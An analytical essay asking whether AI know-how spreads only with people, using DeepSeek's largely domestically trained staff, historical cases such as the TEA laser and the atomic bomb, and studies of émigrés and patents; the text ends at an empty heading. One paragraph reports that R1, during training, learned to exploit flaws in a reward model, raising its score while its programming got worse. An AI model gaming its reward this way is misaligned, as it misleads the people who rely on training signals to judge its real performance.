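# Domestically Trained Teams at DeepSeek and Other Chinese AI Labs: Must Know-How Travel with People?

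## What the Chinese labs are taken to test

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China. It builds large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write and answer questions, and publishes their trained parameters for anyone to download. Its models, like those of a few other Chinese labs, come close to the best in the world, yet most of DeepSeek's researchers graduated from Chinese universities. The skills needed to build such models developed mainly in American labs, and much of what those labs learned was never published. DeepSeek's case therefore bears on the old question of whether such skills spread only when people who have them move, or whether a capable team can acquire them from publications and its own trials.

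The question became pressing on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first prominent model of this kind, o1, only months before. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the two. R1 matched o1 in mathematics, scoring 79.8% against 79.2% on AIME 2024, an American competition for high school students, and 97.3% against 96.4% on the MATH-500 problem set. It came very close in competitive programming, with a Codeforces rating of 2029 against 2061. R1 did worse on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science (71.5% against 75.7%), and much worse on the short factual questions of SimpleQA (30.1% against 47.0%). DeepSeek took o1's figures from official reports because researchers in mainland China had trouble getting access to the model.

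Investors reacted within days, and Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI labs use, lost 17% of its market value. Most of the public argument concerned chips and costs, but Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked at the staff. They found that more than half of the researchers whose careers they could trace had never studied or worked outside China, and they took this as evidence that China can develop first-rate AI researchers "without relying on Western expertise". A Stanford HAI policy brief based on the same data, *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), concluded that the United States has no natural lead in AI talent. But when the two researchers updated their count for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, they also described the staff with American experience as "carrying methods and credentials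 built inside the U.S. research system", which is close to what the other side of the argument believes.

### Tacit and codified knowledge

Knowledge is codified when someone has set it down in a form that a stranger can use, such as a paper, a program, a manual or a published set of model weights. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down. The idea goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example of recognizing a face. Most people can pick out a friend among thousands of strangers, but they cannot explain how, and no written description would let someone else do it equally well. Polanyi admitted that it is hard to say exactly what his remark means. *Tacit knowledge* (2020), a philosophical essay, describes the tacit as whatever a person cannot tell,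 in some suitable sense of "tell".

Model training offers many possible examples of know-how that is hard to write down. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, while engineers track the model's prediction error, called the loss, which should fall steadily but sometimes jumps. The cause may be a batch of corrupt text, an adjustment step that is too large, a rounding problem or a faulty chip, and each needs a different remedy. An engineer who has sat through many failed runs may correctly guess the cause from the shape of the jump without being able to state a rule. A newcomer has to try the possibilities one by one, while the chips cost money. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report, which describes the model underneath R1, states in its abstract that training had no irrecoverable jumps in the loss. This shows that the team could keep a run stable, but the judgement that took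 is harder to learn from reading.

Some of this knowledge does get published, though. While training R1, DeepSeek's researchers used a second model to score answers for helpfulness, and they saw the score climb while R1's results on programming problems got worse. R1 was learning to exploit flaws in the scoring. They published the graph and explained that they had confined rewards of this type to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. Anyone who reads the paper now knows what to watch for. Before publication, this knowledge was tacit in the weak sense that the team had it and outsiders did not. Knowing how to recognise a face is tacit in a stronger sense, because nobody manages to write it down. Publication can spread whatever researchers are able to record, so if little of AI research depends on knowledge of the stronger kind, a lab that reads carefully may not miss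 much.

### DeepSeek and its rivals

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used machine learning to trade. Liang Wenfeng, an engineering graduate of Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, founded the fund with two former classmates. High-Flyer built its first computing cluster in 2019. By 2022 its second cluster held 5,000 Nvidia A100 chips and ran on software that the fund had largely written itself. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced a research effort aimed at artificial general intelligence, and in July it spun this off as DeepSeek, with Liang as chief executive. DeepSeek therefore inherited both hardware and several years of practice in running it, and such practice is one way to gain unwritten know-how without importing it.

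Its main language models followed quickly. Most are "mixtures of experts", large networks in which only a small part processes any given fragment of text.

| Date | Model | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (paper) | DeepSeek LLM | 67 billion parameters; better than Meta's Llama 2 70B on a range of tests |
| May 2024 | V2 | 236 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active at a time |
| December 2024 | V3 | 671 billion parameters, 37 billion active |
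| January 2025 | R1 | Reasoning model built on V3 |
| December 2025 | V3.2 | Cheaper processing of long texts |
| April 2026 | V4 (preview) | Up to 1.6 trillion parameters; takes in a million tokens (word fragments) at once |
| September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | 552 billion parameters; new architecture; handles images |

DeepSeek released the finished version of V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, on 13 August 2026. By then the company was trying to regain ground from Chinese competitors, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026). Franzen (2026) reported for the technology news site VentureBeat that V4.1-Flash came four weeks later with open weights. At the end of October, the only public trace of V5 was three identifiers in DeepSeek's code, described in TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026).

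The competitors have quite different origins. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and its founder, Yang Zhilin, graduated from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 2019, according to Combs's *Who is Zhilin Yang?* (2026). Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models and grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, where its co-founder Tang Jie is a professor. Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China's Surprising AI Leap* (2026) describes Yang as Tang's former student. The e-commerce company Alibaba makes Qwen, a family of open models downloaded more than three billion times, according to Parekh's *AI: China's AI Academics turned Super Entrepreneurs* (2026). ByteDance, which created TikTok, makes the Doubao models.

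DeepSeek is not far ahead of this group. When V4 appeared, Chris McGuire wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 performed about as well on most public tests. Any explanation of DeepSeek's results must therefore also account for similar results at labs led by rather different people.

### The necessity claim and the speed claim

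People who hold that know-how travels with its owners may mean one of two things, and the evidence bears on them differently.

The necessity claim is that frontier know-how, meaning what it takes to build the most capable models at a given date, cannot reach a new place unless people who hold it go there. If this is true, a lab with no returnees (researchers who studied or worked abroad and then took a post in China) and no other experienced recruits will stall below the best models. It will stall even if it reads every paper, downloads every open model and buys the same chips, because part of what it needs was never in the papers. The claim also implies that anyone who looks closely enough at a successful lab will find a carrier, someone who brought the know-how in.

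The speed claim is weaker. It is that know-how can arrive without people, but arrives sooner or more completely when people carry it. If this is right, a lab without returnees will reach a given level later than a similar lab with experienced recruits, and will waste computing time on experiments that a veteran would have quickly ruled out. It may also master some parts of the craft and stay weak in others.

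One case can disprove the first claim but not the second. Let *T*₁ be the time a lab needs to match a newly released frontier model with carriers on its staff, and *T*₀ the time it needs without them. According to the necessity claim, *T*₀ is infinite. According to the speed claim, *T*₀ may be finite but is larger than *T*₁. If a lab with no carriers matches the model, its *T*₀ is finite and the necessity claim is false. But the speed claim could still be true, because nobody can observe *T*₁ for a lab that never hired carriers.

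A single case can still limit how large the advantage of hiring people who bring know-how with them could be. If the lab caught up after four months, such people could have saved it at most four months, unless they would have taken it past the model it was chasing. A short lag is therefore evidence against a large advantage. Measuring the advantage properly would require comparing labs with similar money, chips and aims but different shares of experienced staff. Comparing Moonshot, whose founder took a doctorate in America, with DeepSeek, whose founder studied in Hangzhou, would not isolate the advantage, because the labs also differ in funding and hardware, and a founder's background is a poor guide to the backgrounds of the few hundred other staff.

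A lab with no staff who learned the know-how elsewhere may fall behind because it lacks chips, so its failure does not establish that know-how must travel with people. The presence of returnees at a successful lab does not establish this either, since they may have helped without being indispensable.

The word "reach" is also ambiguous. Suppose a team in Hangzhou works out by trial and error something that a team in San Francisco already knew. This rediscovery has to count against the necessity claim. A defender could reply that no know-how has travelled, so the claim stands, but the claim would then be useless because it would no longer imply that a lab needs returnees, which is what people are arguing about.

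### Conditions for a clean test

To refute the necessity claim, a case must meet four conditions. Together, these rule out the ways people could have brought the know-how to the lab and establish that the lab has it.

*No carriers on the team.* A team that is 95% domestically trained can still fail this condition, because one engineer who has run big training jobs at a foreign lab can teach fifty colleagues. A foreign degree alone does not make someone a carrier. A year abroad studying hydrology teaches nothing about language models, and a doctorate from 2012 predates nearly all the relevant know-how. Whether a team meets the condition depends on who worked on what, where and when, which a count of degrees only approximates.

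*No indirect human contact.* A researcher who never left China may have had a supervisor who trained in America, or may have interned for a summer at an American company's Beijing office. Read literally, this condition would disqualify almost every scientist, because their teachers also learned from other people. A workable version covers only recent know-how specific to frontier models, the kind that a handful of labs built up over the past several years.

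*No copying from model outputs.* In distillation, a lab trains its own model on another model's answers. A Chinese lab that distils an American model picks up abilities that someone else worked out how to produce. High scores would then show only that the lab has the results, not the know-how behind them, so they would not refute the necessity claim even if nobody had travelled. The White House and the leading American labs have accused Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, of distillation on a large scale, as McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations. A lab can draw freely on papers and open weights without spoiling the test, because these are codified knowledge, which is not enough according to the necessity claim.

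The test requires results at the frontier. Once a leading model is a year old, papers and open imitations have usually revealed much of what made it difficult to build, so matching it shows little about unwritten know-how. Nobody has set a maximum lag. R1 comes close to meeting the condition in mathematics and programming. V4 is more doubtful, since DeepSeek itself put it roughly three to six months behind the best American models.

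Most of the disagreement about DeepSeek is over whether these conditions hold. Those who cite the company against the necessity claim point to its team's domestic careers and R1's scores. Their opponents point to the team members who worked abroad, the teachers who trained there, the accusations of distillation and the remaining lag. A lag of a few months weakens the case against the necessity claim but does not defeat it, because the know-how behind a model is unlikely to have become public in so short a time. A single carrier of the know-how in the right job would defeat it, even if everyone else on the team had never left Hangzhou.

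## The case that know-how travels with people

The best evidence that one experienced person can make so much difference comes from sociologists who studied scientists trying to repeat each other's work. They found capable teams that had the relevant papers but failed until they spent time with someone who had already done the work. The sociologists concluded that running an experiment is more like speaking a language than knowing a list of facts. A written account helps readers who already have most of the skill, but it cannot supply the rest, because the writer does not know what each reader lacks and may not know which parts of the routine matter.

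### Lasers and sapphires

The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, where an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this problem in 1968 and announced its laser in early 1970, after two years of military secrecy. The equipment was cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how other laboratories had learned to build the laser. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members. He later interviewed staff at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain.

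Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and some of the sources were as detailed as internal reports. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a go-between who knew all the details but had never built the device.

Part of the trouble was secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" and never enough to let anyone else do it. Other scientists answered their visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which protected their know-how because the visitors did not know what to ask. But even people who wanted to help left things out. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave the example of the laser's big, heavy capacitor, which someone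 working from a circuit diagram would naturally put on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then too long, its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) was too high, and the laser would not fire. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up near the electrode, and would have built the same frame without knowing why.

Experts could also mislead by implying that a task needed more precision than it did. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British laboratory found this machining impossible. Meanwhile, another British team had filed the shapes roughly from templates and an American team had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that a conversation between the two British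 laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

This is the best support for the necessity claim, but it is weaker than it looks. Of the twelve transfers of know-how that Collins mapped, only four involved someone going to work or study at the source laboratory for a time. Visits and telephone calls were enough for the other eight. The learners needed contact with someone who had the skill, but that person seldom had to change jobs. Collins also accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without any help. A British defence laboratory and a French one had built the more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians. He thought the TEA laser was probably an unusually good illustration of his thesis, since the field was so new that few scientists had learned the necessary skills in training. The failures he recorded also came within a few years of the announcement,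 so they show that papers were not enough in that time, but not whether a more persistent team might have succeeded.

His later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), followed a single transfer more closely. A sapphire crystal rings when struck, and its quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Nobody elsewhere had got above about 50 million, though laboratories at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Australia had all tried. Collins watched the Glasgow group learn how to get the higher values.

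Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian physicist then worked for a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow physicists then spent three weeks alone trying twenty ways of hanging a piece of Russian sapphire, but never got above about 20 million. When they reported this to Moscow, the Russian checked the laboratory notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and after a week's work they measured a Q of over 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

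The hard part was hanging the crystal so that almost none of its energy leaked away. The Glasgow group had used steel piano wire, and the Russian used fine silk thread. He kept the thread very short, so that its own vibrations were less likely to match the crystal's. He greased it by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Scottish physicists copied this and found that only some of them had suitable skin. He halved the time spent pumping air out of the chamber, because a rougher vacuum was good enough for trial runs. He also kept making tiny adjustments for days after the Glasgow group would have accepted the figure and stopped.

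Some of this was in print. A book by the Moscow group, available in English since 1985, recommended a fatty film where the thread touched the crystal and even suggested pork fat. A diagram in it showed a very short thread, but readers could easily take that for a simplification. To explain why such information did not get through, Collins distinguished five kinds of knowledge that personal contact can pass on:

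- *Concealed knowledge*: tricks that the expert keeps quiet about, or that a journal has no room for.
- *Mismatched salience*: the two sides pay attention to different details, so the expert does not think to mention something and the learner does not think to ask.
- *Ostensive knowledge*: things that are easy to show and very hard to describe, such as how much grease is enough.
- *Unrecognized knowledge*: habits that matter though neither side realizes it, which the learner copies anyway.
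- *Uncognized knowledge*: abilities like forming a grammatical sentence, which people exercise without knowing how.

Collins thought the last kind played no part in the sapphire case, because both groups had the same general scientific training. The visits also gave the Glasgow physicists confidence that the Russian figures were real, which kept them going through months of failure.

The sapphire study supports the claim that know-how spreads faster when people travel. Years of working from publications had failed at Glasgow, but the group succeeded after two short visits by a Russian and one trip to Moscow. In July 1999, a month after Glasgow's success, an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had independently replicated the Russian results using tungsten wire. If that is right, the know-how could be rediscovered without such visits, but doing so took a very long time.

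### Building the bomb from a diagram

Nuclear weapons are a harder test of the view that know-how travels with people, because governments were willing to spend enormous sums to get them and the designers were under orders not to talk. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that unwritten skill matters so much in designing the weapons that they could in part be "uninvented". If one generation of designers retired without training another, a later one would have to repeat much of the original process of discovery.

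The version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* starts with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. By 1943 physicists understood the principle of the bomb well. Before he became the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Most of the unexpected work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and making the charges go off almost simultaneously.

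MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers. By the 1980s the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but said they still relied on judgement. A newcomer with a good background in physics took about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to write a secret textbook on the subject and given up. Some of these people opposed a ban on nuclear testing and had an interest in saying their skills were irreplaceable. But designers who supported a ban and the laboratories' computer specialists also thought tacit knowledge mattered.

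The most useful evidence for the present question is the record of how the bomb spread, which MacKenzie sets out country by country.

| Country | Work began | First test | Years taken | Extensive contact with earlier designers | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
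| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No |

The Soviet Union had unusually good instructions for building a plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the core of the American bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the bomb. No one from Los Alamos joined the Soviet project. Its scientific leader, Yuli Khariton, first asked for 70 people and ended up needing many times that number. He later said his team had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. The diagram showed them what to build and left them fewer alternatives to explore, but they had to work out the manufacturing themselves. Decades later, Pakistan reportedly took several years to master a proven Chinese design.

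This record comes close to refuting the claim that know-how must travel with people. The Soviet Union, France and China all built nuclear bombs without extensive contact with anyone who had designed one, and their first tests succeeded. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge can be recreated, but that doing so takes a similar amount of time and labour to the first time. Their argument never depended on recreation being impossible.

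The record gives the speed claim only limited support. Britain was the only one of the four later countries with designers from Los Alamos, where its whole mission numbered more than twenty, yet it took a year longer than the Soviet Union. Britain had less money and less plutonium, and other parts of the government were slow to release skilled staff. Its experienced people may still have saved time, but the comparison shows that money and priority can outweigh whatever time such people save. MacKenzie warns against reading the dates as a measure of difficulty, because every country also had to produce its own nuclear material and nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. A crude bomb also takes less skill to build than an advanced one. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that people prepared to take short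 cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three, while France took eight. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that unwritten skill may matter more for the first step into a field than for later ones. A lab that has already trained several large models may likewise gain less from an experienced recruit than a lab that is just starting.

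### How much difference do people make?

Case studies show how know-how passes between people, but there are too few to measure how much the movement of people adds. Economists have tried to measure this with patents. The best-designed attempt uses the Nazi government's April 1933 order to dismiss Jewish civil servants, including university staff, because it made scientists move for reasons unrelated to their research. Of 535 chemistry professors and postdoctoral lecturers in Germany and Austria, 93 lost their posts by 1941, and 26 of them went on to work in the United States.

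Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields, compared with the fields of other German chemists. A draft of the study by Moser and colleagues from 2013 gives the details. They took the 166 classes of American patent in which the German and Austrian academics had patented anything between 1920 and 1970. In 60 of the classes at least one of the patents belonged to an émigré to America. The other 106 had patents only by chemists who had stayed behind or gone elsewhere, and these served as the comparison group. The estimate is a difference between two differences:

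effect = (change after 1933 in émigré fields) − (change after 1933 in comparison fields)

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected all these branches of chemistry alike, but the émigrés may still have chosen fields that were about to grow quickly in America anyway. The economists therefore made a second estimate based on the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when none could have chosen a field with exile in mind. This gave a rise of 71%, which suggests that the émigrés had, if anything, ended up in less promising fields. The estimates shrank most when the economists allowed for the continuation of each field's earlier trend, so some of the growth may already have been under way.

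This is a fairer comparison of people with documents than most, because American inventors could read German chemists' patents in both groups of fields, but only one group also had émigrés working in the country. Most of the increase came from inventors who were new to these fields, many of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Established inventors did not become more productive. The émigrés therefore seem to have drawn people in and trained them, as we would expect if people carry know-how. But Americans were inventing in all these fields before the émigrés arrived and continued to invent in the fields that received none, so the increase supports only the speed claim.

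Arrivals also do not always raise local output. Moser and colleagues cite work by George Borjas and Kirk Doran on the Soviet mathematicians who came to America after the Cold War. Established American mathematicians published less in the fields where the newcomers were active, possibly because both groups were competing for the same journal space and other resources.

Know-how may also flow back to the countries that emigrants left. In *Ethnic Scientific Communities and International Technology Diffusion*, Kerr (2008) used names on American patents to estimate how many inventors belonged to each ethnic community, then related the strength of these communities to manufacturing output in their home countries. A 10% stronger connection to American research went with 1% to 3% more output, an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.3. If the relationship holds over larger changes, doubling the connection would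 go with about 7% to 23% more. These estimates compare countries and industries with stronger and weaker connections, because the study had no group without any connection.

Prosperity at home might strengthen the communities abroad, which would produce the same correlation. Kerr therefore also used changes in American immigration quotas, which altered the size of the communities for reasons outside the home countries' control. The effect was especially strong in high-technology industries and among Chinese economies, so Kerr's is the statistical study closest to the DeepSeek case. It too supports only the speed claim, since a country with a weaker connection produced somewhat less but did not stop producing. The emigrants in the study were inventing in America, but their knowledge could reach China through correspondence, visits or business, so a lab that employed no returnees might still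 have benefited.

*Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) traced citations of important semiconductor patents within the United States. A patent must cite the earlier inventions it builds on, so citations show who used whose ideas. Later inventors drew heavily on ideas from nearby in only some regions, above all Silicon Valley. The paper also tracked inventors who changed employers and found that these moves influenced how knowledge spread locally.

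The regional differences fit the view that people carry ideas between firms, since Silicon Valley's engineers are known for changing jobs. But they do not fit well with the claim that know-how must travel with people, because anyone can read a patent, and citations from other regions show that inventors used the same ideas without a local colleague to explain them. Citations are also poor evidence of skill, because an inventor can cite a design without being able to manufacture it.

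None of these statistical studies was designed to test whether acquiring know-how without personal contact is impossible. Researchers would have to find places with no such contact and check whether all of them failed. The history of the atomic bomb comes closest to this test, and the places without extensive contact succeeded.

### What AI labs leave out of their papers

The argument that AI know-how travels with people starts from how much the leading labs have stopped publishing. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a technical report with detailed exam scores but, citing competition and safety, withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, the make-up of the training data and the training method. Much like the early papers on the TEA laser, the report showed what OpenAI had done without enabling anyone else to do it.

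Most of what such a report omits is concealed knowledge in Collins's sense, and some of it could be written down on a single page. The results of failed experiments are harder to pass on in writing. A lab may try hundreds of changes to a model's design or data and keep a handful. Many of the rest look promising in a small model but stop helping in a large one. A researcher who saw them fail can tell a new employer which ideas to skip as the need arises, without taking any documents. Some of the researcher's judgement may also be ostensive or unrecognized, such as a sense that a training run is about to go wrong.

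Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American labs were guarding their methods so poorly that a Chinese lab could acquire them by offering $100 million to someone who knew them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million amount to a few lines of code.

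Amodei's example fits poorly with the claim that know-how must travel with people. A few lines of code are among the easiest kinds of knowledge to write down. An employee could take them to a rival, but a hacker could also steal them, someone could leak them in a careless email, or a clever outsider might discover them independently. If many valuable secrets are like this, that is a reason to protect them, but also a reason to doubt that they need a human carrier.

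AI differs from the laser in two further ways that make learning from a distance easier. First, software can be copied exactly. Two laboratories following the same circuit diagram could end up with wires of different lengths, but labs that run the same published program on the same kind of chip have far fewer accidental differences to worry about. Second, outsiders can test a leading model's abilities themselves. Anyone with access to OpenAI's o1 could see that a reasoning model worked, whereas the Glasgow physicists needed to meet the Russians before they were sure that the sapphire figures were worth pursuing. Large training runs still involve thousands of chips that fail unpredictably, so the comparison with lasers holds up best for experience with hardware.

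### What researchers' pay says about their knowledge

One argument that know-how travels with people is that companies would not pay fortunes for researchers if their papers contained everything that mattered. In the summer of 2025, Meta was recruiting for a new superintelligence laboratory. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that offers of that size went to very few senior people and were not simple signing bonuses. The *New York Times* reported that one researcher, 24-year-old Matt Deitke, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million.

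Such sums look less strange next to the cost of computing. If a lab spends $10 billion a year on chips and electricity, a package of $250 million over four years, or $62.5 million a year, is about 0.6% of that budget. Someone whose advice saves even 1% of the budget saves the lab $100 million a year, which is more than they are paid. But the pay is equally justified whether the savings come from remembering what failed at a previous employer or from being unusually good at guessing what will fail next.

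Deitke's career suggests that Meta wanted him for his ability. He had led work on Molmo, a model that handles images and text, at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, and had then co-founded a start-up. He had not come from OpenAI or another lab with a secret frontier model, and Meta could already download much of what he had made, because the institute had released Molmo's weights and training data. Meta may have been paying for talent, or for practical judgement that the released files did not contain, but it can hardly have been paying mainly for a rival's secrets. Its offers to OpenAI's staff are easier to explain as an attempt to buy secrets, but OpenAI could choose from the ablest researchers in the field, so its staff would have been expensive anyway.

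The four-year contracts also suggest that the pay is partly for future work. A secret about training methods loses its value as other labs discover it or find something better, which in AI may take only months, so a company that wanted only the secret would do best to pay at once for a few long conversations. But spreading the pay over four years also discourages recruits from leaving for another bidder, and Meta may have been willing to pay extra just to weaken a competitor. A better test would compare the offers made to equally accomplished researchers with and without experience at a frontier lab. The difference would be a rough price for the know-how.

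Even if much of the money does pay for know-how, it is evidence that hiring people who have that know-how helps a lab progress faster. Meta had been training large models for years and already had chips, money and experienced staff, so it was paying to catch up sooner. To the extent that the money pays for ability, the argument begins to favour the other side, because a lab that can recruit the best graduates of China's universities can hire able people who have never worked in California.

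## The case that publications and local effort are enough

Able graduates still have to learn how to build a frontier model. There are two arguments that they can do so in China without help from anyone who has built one elsewhere. People often treat these as a single argument, but they rest on different views of what the work requires.

The argument from publication is that the important knowledge is already written down. Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, in a 2017 paper. Other researchers have since published thousands of refinements, and Meta and other companies have released the weights of whole models. A competent team with enough chips can read the papers, download the code and start work. If this is right, it hardly matters whether anyone travels, and the necessity claim and the speed claim both fail.

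The argument from practice is that much of the know-how is tacit, but a good team can develop its own by running experiments and learning from the failures, much as the Soviet, French and Chinese bomb designers did. This takes time and wastes computation, so experienced recruits might well have shortened the process. The argument therefore contradicts only the claim that know-how must travel with people.

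If publications are enough, a new lab should come close to the frontier soon after it gets its chips, and rivals should gain little by hiring its staff. If the know-how comes from practice, the lab should need a long period of trial and error, after which its staff should be worth poaching.

### Liang Wenfeng's account

DeepSeek's founder has used both arguments. He rarely speaks in public, but he gave two long interviews to Waves, an offshoot of the Chinese business news outlet 36Kr. Yu Lili (于丽丽, 2023) interviewed him for *The Madness of High-Flyer* in May 2023, just after High-Flyer named its new AI company. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* is an English translation of the second interview, from July 2024, two months after the release of V2.

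In 2023 Liang argued mostly from published work. He told Yu that language models all rested on published papers and code, so both big companies and start-ups would have their own by 2024 at the latest. Copying an existing model was cheap because it took only a few training runs, or some further training of an open model. Research cost more because it required many experiments and comparisons and more capable staff.

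DeepSeek released its first general-purpose language model about six months later, in November 2023. It beat Llama 2 70B, whose weights Meta had released, but was well behind GPT-4, whose design OpenAI had kept secret. So papers and code were enough for DeepSeek to quickly reach about the level of the models that other companies had published, but not the frontier.

By 2024 Liang was putting more weight on practice. He still maintained that there are "no secrets in technology", but added that replication takes time and money. Nvidia's chips, he said, are easy to copy in theory, but a rival would have to build a team from scratch and catch up with the next generation. When Yu asked how a company that published its methods could protect itself, he said its value lay in its team, whose members "accumulate know-how" as they work. That answer makes sense only if the papers leave something out.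 DeepSeek seems to have acted on the same belief when it first took outside money in 2026, after several core researchers had left. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed*, called a ban on poaching talent the "hardest red line" in the deal.

Liang also estimated how much the published knowledge left out. In his view, the best Chinese labs needed about twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their model designs and training methods were weaker. Learning less from each piece of data might double that again, to four times as much. He thought the design of Meta's Llama, which anyone could copy, was two generations behind the best in efficiency. These were guesses, since he could not see inside OpenAI or Google, but he had every reason to know what the papers contained. If they were roughly right, a lab that relied on publications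 in mid-2024 needed about four times the computing power of the best foreign labs, and could reduce that only by doing its own research.

On computer chips, Liang came close to the view that know-how travels with people. He said that many Chinese chip projects struggle because they lack a technical community and have only "second-hand information". He proposed that China have people working at the frontier themselves.

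### Hiring for ability

Yu asked in 2023 whether DeepSeek would recruit from labs such as OpenAI and Facebook AI Research. Liang replied that experienced people were the right choice for short-term goals, but that basic ability, creativity and love of the work mattered more in the long run, and China had plenty of suitable candidates. Recent graduates and people one or two years out of university filled most of High-Flyer's core technical posts. Liang did not deliberately avoid experienced people, but he thought they would say at once how to do something, whereas a beginner has to work it out repeatedly and may find a solution that suits the present case better. The history of the TEA laser gives this some support, since experts misled one British laboratory about how precisely it had to machine the electrodes.

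Liang's confidence came partly from finance. Quantitative trading came to China from the United States, and the founders of almost all the leading Chinese funds had worked for American or European ones. Yu named High-Flyer as the only exception, and it still reached 100 billion yuan under management within six years. A fund's size reflects its marketing as well as its skill, so this is weak evidence about know-how, but it explains why Liang did not think a local team needed a veteran to guide it.

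In 2024 he described the people behind V2 as mostly fresh graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and some who had graduated a few years earlier. He said none had returned from overseas, and that the world's 50 best researchers might not be in China, "but perhaps we can train such talents ourselves". He was speaking of one model's team, but Zegart and Johnston found people with foreign experience when they traced DeepSeek's researchers.

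Other evidence also shows that the staff were young. LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), a summary of a Chinese report, covers 172 researchers who worked on the company's first three generations of models. More than 70% were under 30, and more than 70% had only a bachelor's or master's degree. Before 2025, DeepSeek hired new graduates and former interns, and almost never experienced professionals. People this young cannot have had long careers at foreign labs, though some could have spent a summer or a year at one.

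Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney told Times Higher Education (*DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war*, 2025) that many of DeepSeek's recruits had worked on national AI projects at research institutes in Tsinghua and Peking universities. If so, Chinese universities had already taught them how to do research, and DeepSeek did not have to create all its know-how in-house. This helps the case for local training, but it also means the training took longer than the lab's short history suggests.

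Liang apparently thinks the shortage of AI talent is temporary. In a transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors, partly translated by the business newsletter The Low Down, he argues that such shortages end in two or three years because training people is fast, and he compares AI researchers with the first web developers. Liang has not confirmed the recording behind the transcript. Fortune (2026) reported that Bloomberg had not verified the posts about it, although he had suspended a new round of fundraising partly out of frustration at them. By comparison, American weapons designers thought a newcomer needed about five years to learn their trade.

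### Learning by running experiments

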